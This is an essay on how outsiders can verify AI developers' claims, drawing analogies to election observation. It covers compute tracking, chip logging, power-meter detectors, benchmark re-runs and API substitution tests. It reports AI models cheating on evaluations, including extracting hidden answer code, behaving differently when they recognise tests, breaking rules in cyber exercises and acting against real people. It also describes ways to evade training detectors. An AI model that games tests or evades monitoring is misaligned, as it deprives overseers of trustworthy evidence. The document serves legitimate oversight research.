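Ichino and Schündeln point out that observers in Ghana had previously concentrated on election day, so parties may already have learned to cheat earlier, during the registration period.

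Political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argued in 2012 that this kind of shift can leave a country worse off. According to *Obsolete Observers?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their research, governments that expect monitors on election day rely more on manipulation beforehand, which is less likely to bring criticism or punishment. Their example is Armenia after the OSCE condemned its 2003 election. Many of these pre-election tactics do more damage to government than ballot stuffing, because a government that takes control of the courts or the press to win one election still controls them afterwards.

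One objection is that governments decide whether to invite monitors, and a ruler who is already tightening control may do so to look respectable. Researchers comparing countries could then blame the monitors for what the ruler was going to do anyway. They can't easily randomise which countries receive missions, so the evidence for this kind of harm is weaker than the evidence for displacement between Ghanaian registration centres.

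According to The Wilson Quarterly, Simpser and Donno think monitoring still prevents a return to ballot stuffing and is especially useful in countries that have not yet had sophisticated missions. They propose a public rating of leaders' democratic records that could affect those leaders' careers after they leave office. Ichino and Schündeln recommend the more direct remedy of sending more observers to registration and other early stages.

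### Do AI developers act on what outsiders find?

Outsiders see much less of AI development than election observers see of voting. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model and its tests. The developers had run 68% of the evaluations internally. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have limited access and little time.

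*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Harvard Belfer Center, November 2026) examines what happened after outsiders found a problem. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these, the researchers extracted 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a real hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk.

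The researchers then looked for a response to each of the 179 findings. They counted only specific and proportionate steps, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly said were a response to the finding. For 154 findings (86%), they found none. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

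Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings that had no documented fix. A company might fix a problem quietly, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found it, perhaps to avoid admitting that its own tests had missed something. Some of the 25 documented fixes might also have happened without an outside report, because the company's own staff had found the same fault. The study has no comparison group of similar problems that outsiders didn't report, so it can't show how many fixes the reports caused.

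It also can't measure deterrence. If a developer fixes a model because it expects outside testing, there will be no adverse finding to count. Judging Ghana's observers by how many complaints the authority acted on would have missed the 4,600 names that never reached the register.

The study shows that the public usually cannot tell whether a developer has dealt with a serious finding. Developers could easily change that by publishing a reply to each one.

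### Audits at random times

Random timing could show whether audits change what developers do. Imagine five developers whose rules require a safety team to approve each new model before staff may use it. Every week, a verifier draws lots to decide which developers to visit without notice. An automatic log, which the developer cannot edit, records all approvals and all use of new models, whether or not anyone visits.

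The verifier can later compare three kinds of week. If staff use an unapproved model in 10% of weeks with a visit, 30% of weeks just after one, and 20% of all other weeks, the visits have mostly delayed the rule-breaking, just as Ghana's party agents moved registrations to the next centre. If the rate just after a visit is instead 20%, the same as in other weeks, the visits have prevented some of it.

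The log is essential because auditors will find more problems in the weeks they visit simply by looking harder. In Ghana, the official register supplied the same kind of figures for every area, with or without an observer. A developer would know about the log, though, so no week would be completely unobserved, and the experiment would measure only what a visit adds to the log's effect.

The verifier would also need about 200 weeks with a visit and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Five developers would provide these in a little over a year and a half if half of all weeks had visits. In practice it would take longer, because weeks at the same company resemble each other, as neighbours' votes do.

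The Ghanaian design also needed 26 constituencies with no observers. There are too few frontier developers to leave a large group unaudited, so researchers who randomized the timing of audits would learn little about effects that spread through the whole industry, such as every company becoming more careful once audits begin.

Surprise matters as much as chance. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* notes that officials may predict where observers will go and cheat elsewhere. A developer that knows the date of an audit can likewise postpone a risky experiment until the auditors have left. (Some AI systems also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem covered in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, so an unannounced visit may surprise the company but not the model.)

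### Where the pressure could move

If outsiders test only released models, the easiest place for a developer to move risky work is inside the company. The developer can delay a release and let its own staff use the model in the meantime. In Ghana, parties moved fraud most easily in their strongholds, where they faced little local competition. The same could happen at a developer, because its competitors have no observers inside the company. An audit that covers internal models would remove much of the advantage of keeping a model in-house.

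A developer could also pass a test before release and then weaken a safeguard in an update a month later. Or it could work hardest on the risks that outsiders measure, such as help with cyberattacks, and neglect those that nobody tests. Verifiers could check for both by returning at random times after release and keeping some of their tests secret.

The most damaging effect of outside audits might be that companies put fewer safety concerns in writing. If outsiders start reading internal safety reports, managers may ask staff to raise concerns by phone instead. The records would then show fewer problems, and the company's own safety team would have less information to work with. A verifier could watch for a sudden fall in the number of written concerns after audits begin, and interview staff to find out whether there were fewer problems or people had just stopped writing them down.

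## Can outsiders verify how much computing power a developer uses?

Unlike a safety report, a data centre that draws as much electricity as a small city can't be hidden. Its power lines, generators and cooling equipment stand outside, where anyone can photograph them, so outsiders can estimate how many AI chips the site can run. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, and most methods need the developer's help.

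### Counting fans from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group tracks AI data centres using public evidence. Its staff learn of sites from news reports, company announcements and social media posts, then study satellite images. They distinguish a data centre from a warehouse by its combination of large cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. For one Amazon site in Mississippi, they knew only the county, so they searched it for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to Amazon's buildings in Indiana.

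Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment is a good guide to a site's power use. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from visible details, such as the number and width of its fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document lists the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

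Outsiders can also learn from permits. Backup generators burn diesel, so US data centers normally need an air quality permit, and the application usually gives the number and size of the generators. Anyone can follow Epoch AI's calculations. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model privately.

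Epoch AI's power estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of reference values from other evidence, such as known chip numbers. That range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model with the same reference data. For new sites, it expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

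### The turbines in Memphis

Aerial photographs can also disprove a specific claim. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and brought in gas turbines to power it. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives the chronology as told by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the turbines. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April SELC arranged a flight over the site and photographed 35.

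Days later the city's mayor said that only 15 turbines were running. SELC arranged another flight on 24 April, this time with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 in operation. Gas Outlook reported that 33 were giving off heat. SELC was not neutral, but anyone who doubted its count could check it against the images.

In June, SELC gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit, and the county approved the other 15. The legal threat probably mattered as much as the photographs. The dispute soon moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed more turbines. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal drone footage of that site. Mississippi's regulator approved 41 turbines there in March 2026, and the NAACP sued the next month.

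A thermal image, unlike an ordinary photograph, shows whether a turbine is running, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing with the electricity.

### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at a campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each of the campus's eight buildings at 103 MW of IT power, which covers the servers and network equipment but not the cooling. For the Nvidia servers in the first building, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,833 watts per chip, including the chip's share of the rest of the server, and adds 14% for other IT equipment.

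1,833 W × 1.14 = 2,090 W per chip

103,000,000 W / 2,090 W = about 49,300 chips

Each of these chips is rated at 2.53 times the speed of an H100, an older Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. The building therefore has the computing power of about 125,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's published estimate of 127,000.

The figure of 103 MW came from Crusoe, a company involved in building the campus. In September 2026 Oracle said that six finished buildings had 618 MW, exactly six times 103. The two companies' figures agree, but this doesn't test the satellite method. Epoch AI's six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. If Epoch AI had only an estimate of IT power that might be off by a factor of 1.4, the number of chips could be anywhere from 35,000 to 69,000.

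A wrong guess about the type of chip can greatly distort an estimate of a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. The site has the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. Epoch AI often has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying a few months before the site opened.

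### What capacity can't reveal

A site's capacity limits how much training it can do. Together, the eight Abilene buildings could in theory perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a 90-day training run would use about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Outsiders would know OpenAI was wrong if it claimed ten times that amount for 90 days at the site. But a reported run of 10²⁶ operations could easily be true, because the campus might have spent more than 98% of its time answering customers' questions.

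If rules got stricter as training runs got larger, developers would gain by underreporting how much computing power they use, but capacity estimates can reveal only overreporting.

Outsiders may not even know who is using a data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, often on secret terms. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative.

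Outsiders can also estimate the total from a developer's spending. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100s. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing suggests 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

Anthropic's power figure comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI allows for a larger error in the power figure because OpenAI may be biased, just as an election observer would allow for bias in a party agent's account of a rival's votes.

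### Chips that keep their own records

To learn what the chips did, a verifier needs records of their work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get these records, inspired by nuclear inspections. During training, each chip's memory holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of those weights and calculate a hash of it, the same kind of number that Venezuela's voting machines print on their tally sheets. The moments have to be random because a developer who could predict them could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

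The developer would keep the snapshot, while the hash would stay in protected memory on the chip or go to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later choose chips at random from a directory that lists their owners. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. For every hash, the developer would have to show a training record that leads to the matching snapshot. The record would include the data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training.

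Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing power as the original. Inspectors would instead repeat a short stretch of training from each of a few checkpoints and see whether each result was close to the next checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because of small variations in the hardware. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would do this on isolated computers that both sides trust.

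The main weakness of Shavit's proposal is that a developer might forge the training record. Other researchers had already fooled an early version of the checkpoint test, and Shavit left designing a reliable one as an open problem. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and some chips would need exemptions because they do other work, such as climate modelling.

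Staffing the inspections looked easier. Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations. Finishing that run in 30 days would take about 1,270 chips, or 0.013% of the total. For a 90% chance of catching one of them within a month, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

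### How many chips to inspect

The detection formula from the Zambian example implies that outsiders would need about 300 random inspections to have a 95% chance of catching a developer that misuses 1% of its listed chips, and about 3,000 if it misuses 0.1%.

One per cent of the Abilene campus could supply about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, six times the run in Shavit's example. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 0.16% of the campus, so inspectors would have to check about 1,900 chips. They should therefore decide on the smallest run they want to catch before they choose the sample size.

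Inspectors also need to see what a chip did in the past. Suppose a developer misuses 1% of its chips, but only one week in ten. An inspector who can see only what a chip is doing during a visit has a 0.1% chance of finding misuse each time, and would need about 3,000 visits. If the chips keep reliable logs, 300 visits are enough.

The formula also works only if each check is independent of the others, which is often false in a data centre. Nvidia sells the chips at Abilene in racks of 72. Imagine a site with 1,400 such racks, or 100,800 chips, where the developer uses 14 whole racks for a secret run. An inspector opens five random racks and checks all 360 chips. The formula gives a 97% chance of finding the secret run, but the actual chance is about 5%, because the chips in a rack are all doing the same job and the inspector has made only five independent checks.

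This is the same problem as neighbours who vote alike, but it is easier to fix. Checking one random chip from each of 300 random racks restores the 95% chance of catching the cheating, whether it fills whole racks or involves only a few chips in each.

### Accounting for every hour

Poll workers account for every blank ballot, including the unused ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a similar method for chips, called compute accounting, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The developer lists every job its chips have done, and the verifier checks the entries, for instance by repeating parts of some jobs. The developer then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

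A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms jobs that used 6.9 million, 300,000 are unaccounted for. A developer couldn't complete a forbidden run that needs a million chip-hours with one month's unaccounted hours, but over four months they would add up to 1.2 million, so the verifier has to keep a running total.

A developer could also overstate how much computing power a job used, for example by reporting 1,000 chip-hours for a job that took 700 and secretly using the other 300. To catch this, the verifier has to know how fast the job should run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the problems that still need research.

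Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could eventually verify compliance without the others:

1. security features built into the chips, which log what they do;
2. network taps, which copy the data passing between chips;
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence services.

Features inside the chip could reveal the most, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's maker. Some taps and sensors could be added to chips already in use. Satellite images only supplement the six methods.

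Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how well they keep it. Baker and colleagues expect developers will be able to evade the first three layers until research makes substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that inspectors with access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the great majority of other methods need years of work. One possible exception is a secure processor attached to an existing chip to check its work. They think engineers could design and test one in under two years. They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a link to the outside just fast enough for text. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't exchange the much larger updates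 needed to join an efficient large training run. The verifier wouldn't have to see any of the developer's code.

### Experiments in 2026

During AI training, chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect this pattern. The meter needed only two readings a second to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no attempt to hide them.

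The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. But all the power readings came from a simulation, and other work with a regular cycle can set off the alarm.

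Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a real chip, an Nvidia H200, with a sensor clamped around its power supply. A detector learned the pattern of current the chip drew during permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

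The operator can defeat this detector by tampering with the recordings of permitted work. The verifier uses about 28 minutes of them to decide how unusual a signal must be to count as suspicious. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. The detector still caught undisguised training and raised no extra false alarms, so a verifier who tested it on those two measures would have thought it was working.

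In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stated that nobody had systematically tested such detectors against deliberate evasion. Kimpson cites two other studies from 2026 that did. Their detectors identified training with 97% to 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, but one caught only 43% of the best-disguised training.

Outsiders could also check a record of the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that hashes all the data passing through the centre's outside connections. The verifier receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and the developer has to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. By the detection formula, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96%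 chance of finding at least one. The device exists only as a design, though the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. A developer could still train a secret model inside the data centre, but would find it hard to get the results out over those connections.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot on two servers with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. Lucid builds the monitoring system, and the institute plans attacks on it without showing Lucid the plans. They have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. One goal is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%. The project will run for 18 months. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

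### The cluster that isn't on the list

These checks cover only chips the verifier knows about. If a developer trains a secret model in an unlisted building, the share of misused chips on the list is zero, so no number of inspections will find any. Cankaya and colleagues, as well as Lucid, exclude unlisted chips from what their systems can check. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* does the same, and its author expects the solution to be more political than technical.

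Satellites can help complete the list of data centres by detecting their heat, much as a queue of voters can reveal an unlisted polling station, but the list is still far from complete. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The sites it misses are more likely to be under 100 MW. But a 99 MW site could hold 47,000 of the chips used at Abilene, enough for a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is about 70 times the size of the run Shavit's inspectors were supposed to catch.

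Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make suitable chips, so monitors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to its owner. If sales records show that a developer bought 100,000 chips but it lists only 90,000, the developer has to explain the other 10,000. The comparison won't reveal chips that someone smuggled, bought through a front company or acquired before tracking began. Small clusters matter too, because a developer could link several groups of about 5,000 chips for one large training run.

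### Compared with a parallel vote tabulation

A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) depends on a complete list of polling stations, a sample that the observers choose, records made at the count, and copies that the election authority can't take back. Methods for checking compute meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Method | Complete list? | Who chooses what to check? | Record made at the source? | Copy outside the developer's control? |
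|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVT | Usually, from the authority | Observers | Yes, at the count | Yes |
| Satellite images | No | Outsiders | Yes, but only of buildings and equipment | Yes |
| Chip inspections | Only if someone tracks all chips | Verifier | Yes, during training | Only if the hashes leave the site |
| Hashed traffic | Only for connections with a device | Verifier | Yes, as data passes | Yes, but only hashes |
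| Power meters | Only for sites with a meter | Nobody, since they run all the time | Yes, as the chips draw power | Yes, if the verifier controls the meter |

Letting the verifier choose the sample is the easiest condition to meet, if the developer allows inspections at all. Distributing copies of the training records is harder, because a developer won't give them to a rival the way an election authority gives tally sheets to party agents. Publishing a hash of each record on the day the training run ends largely solves this, because the hash reveals almost nothing about the model but makes any later change to the record detectable.

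Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies start doing this voluntarily for their large training runs. It needs no new chips and no treaty, but it wouldn't prove that a company had disclosed all its runs.

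## Can outsiders check a developer's safety claims?

A hash can prove that nobody has changed a training record since the run, but not that the resulting model is safe. For that, outsiders have to check the developer's own claims. Suppose a developer releases a model with four statements:

1. The model answered 74.2% of the questions on a science test correctly.
2. Its filters block 99% of requests for help with stealing passwords.
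3. The safety team approved the release before launch.
4. The remaining risk is low.

Anyone with the model and the questions can rerun the science test, much as officials can recount a box of ballots. Outsiders can also count the filter's failures, once both sides agree on which requests to try. Whether the safety team approved the release is a factual question, but outsiders need the company's records to answer it. The last statement is a judgment, and two careful people can read the same evidence and disagree, so a verifier can check only the facts and reasoning behind it.

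### Running the test again

Re-running a developer's tests is the closest equivalent to a parallel vote tabulation (PVT), because an outsider produces a second figure to check against the official one. Epoch AI compared the scores reported by eight developers with scores from its own runs of GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
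|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. A gap has to be about twice the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For Llama 4 Maverick, that would be 5.5 points, and the gap was 2.8.

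This rules out large inflation of scores but not small inflation. If a developer added three points to its true score and the standard error was 2.7, the comparison would detect the inflation only about 20% of the time. Mistral's figure came from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the other seven figures, six were higher than Epoch AI's, which would happen about 6% of the time if each was equally likely to be higher or lower.

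The comparison is also more lenient than it needs to be. The standard errors roughly match the uncertainty from drawing a fresh set of 198 questions, but both sides used the same questions, so some of that uncertainty cancels out. If developers published their results question by question, outsiders could detect much smaller differences.

A large gap between a developer's claim and an outsider's measurement can have an innocent cause. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. After o3's release the following April, Epoch AI, which runs the test, measured about 10%, a worse result than OpenAI had originally stated (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test, but Epoch AI still published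 the lower figure.

Both figures could be accurate. BusinessGhana reports that one version of the test had 180 problems and the other 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model also did worse on the foundation's reasoning tests.

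A tally sheet shows the polling station's name and code so that nobody compares it with the wrong result. A reported score needs a similar label that gives the exact model version, the question set, the number of attempts and the computing power allowed per attempt.

An outside evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and another 15 by cheating would score 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 75% if the evaluator counts it as success, and 71% if the evaluator excludes those 15 tasks. METR said its measurement depended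 heavily on this choice.

Some tests need a version of the model that the public never gets. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. In simulated exercises, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Testing without the filters shows what the model would attempt if they failed, whereas a test of the public product would have measured the model and its filters together.

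Dangerous tests also need a secure place to run. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of them, and it resumed most of its testing only around the start of October 2026 (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Is the public getting the tested model?

A good test score offers little assurance if the developer tests one model and serves another. Programmers usually reach a model through an API, which takes a request and returns the model's reply. A provider could charge for an expensive model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one.

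To check whether a provider is serving the model it claims to serve, an outsider can send the same requests to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the replies. Replies are partly random, so this takes many requests. Suppose that when asked to name a colour, the real model answers "blue" 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 40% of the time. If the provider uses the substitute for every reply, about 47 requests give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If it uses the substitute for only one reply in ten, the share of "blue" falls from 60% to 58%, and the same chance of detection requires about 4,700 requests.

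*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared whole replies from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights Meta had published, and found a difference at 11 of them. A difference doesn't prove deception, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money, which slightly changes what it writes.

A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore proposes requests that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't tell when someone is checking. Cai, Shi and colleagues also found that asking a model its name doesn't reveal whether it has been compressed, because the compressed version gives the same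 name.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the problem of honest providers who use different settings. The method calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Changing a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, tends to make all the replies more or less surprising together, so the method adjusts for that. It then counts the replies that are still very surprising, since these may come from a substitute model.

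The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 services that appeared honest. In 13 of 16 set-ups where a provider replaced one reply in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time using 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in API charges. In one of the other three, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

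Resellers are a bigger worry than well-known providers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with another model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it.

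All these tests need a reference that the outsider trusts. Published weights can serve as one, and so can the developer's own service when the outsider is testing a reseller. But the developer of a closed model controls both the service and the only copy of the weights. An evaluator who tests such a model before release could keep its replies to a secret set of requests, then later send the same requests to the public service and compare the replies. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures for this purpose. Ordinary updates would also change the replies, so a mismatch would mean little unless the developer announced each update.

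### Twenty-five failures in 1,000

The filter from the beginning supposedly blocks 99% of requests for help with stealing passwords. A verifier draws 1,000 such requests at random and sends them in. If the claim is true, about 10 should get through, and the chance of exactly k failures is

C(1000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1000 − k),

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests fail. Adding up the chances for 25 failures or more gives about 0.00004. So if 25 requests get through, either the claim is false or something has happened that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 audits. The filter's true failure rate is probably between 1.6% and 3.7%.

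The calculation assumes 1,000 separate requests. To save time, a verifier might instead write 50 requests in 20 versions each. If the filter treats all 20 versions alike, one bad request produces 20 failures and two produce 40. There will then be at least 25 failures whenever two or more of the 50 requests get through, which has about a 9% chance of happening even if the developer's claim is true. Neighbours who vote alike create the same problem for election monitors. The remedy is to write more requests with fewer versions of each.

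The developer may also object that the verifier's requests were harder than the ones users send. That objection would be reasonable if its 99% figure referred to real traffic. A fair sample would come from the real requests, but those are private and the developer holds the list. The two sides could agree beforehand on how to draw the sample and have someone other than the developer draw it.

Random trials are good at measuring how often something fairly common happens. AISI ran each model through cyber tests 475 times and counted how often it broke the rules to reach the goal. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The gap between these two models is probably real, but GPT-5.5, at 11.4%,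 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%, could easily have the same underlying rate.

### No failures in 1,000

Suppose that none of the 1,000 requests gets through. The 3/f rule of thumb from the Zambian example also works in reverse, so the verifier can be 95% confident that the filter fails no more than about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, of the time. If people send a million such requests a year, up to about 3,000 could still get through. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

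An error of 0.3% rarely changes who wins an election, because a few wrong sheets usually have little effect on the total. But a single set of working instructions for a weapon could do enormous harm, however many other requests the filter blocked.

Random trials can miss weaknesses that attackers find, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past the filter. A verifier who runs 1,000 random trials has a 1% chance of finding such a wording. An attacker whose software tries 300,000 wordings has a 95% chance, and can then reuse and share the one that works. The developer could truthfully say that the filter blocks 99.999% of wordings even though the attacker can get past it every time by reusing that wording.

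For deliberate attacks, the effort needed to break a safeguard is therefore a better measure than the average block rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, but breaking one model took experts 40 times as much effort as breaking another released six months earlier. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a general method of getting round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found that the cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

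The time it takes to break a developer's safeguards depends on who is attacking. Suppose a developer claims that it takes at least 100 hours. A team that succeeds in ten hours has disproved the claim, but a team that gives up after 100 hours hasn't proved it, because a more skilled team might be faster.

Auditors disagree about how much sampling can contribute. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour outside test environments. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, objects that sampling people's interactions with a model can't reveal new problems before they happen. Verifiers probably need both random samples to measure common failures and skilled attackers to look for rare ones.

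### Did the company follow its own rules?

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Outsiders can't watch a developer apply its framework, but they can keep copies and compare the promises with what the developer does in public.

The Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, checks developers' safety claims on a website called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its findings. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. xAI had itself published the rule and released the model, so only the rule's meaning was left to dispute.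 A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit, which is suspicious but proves nothing by itself.

Google's case was harder to settle from outside. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the mode's score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model. Only Google's records could show which model Deep Think used and what tests Google had run.

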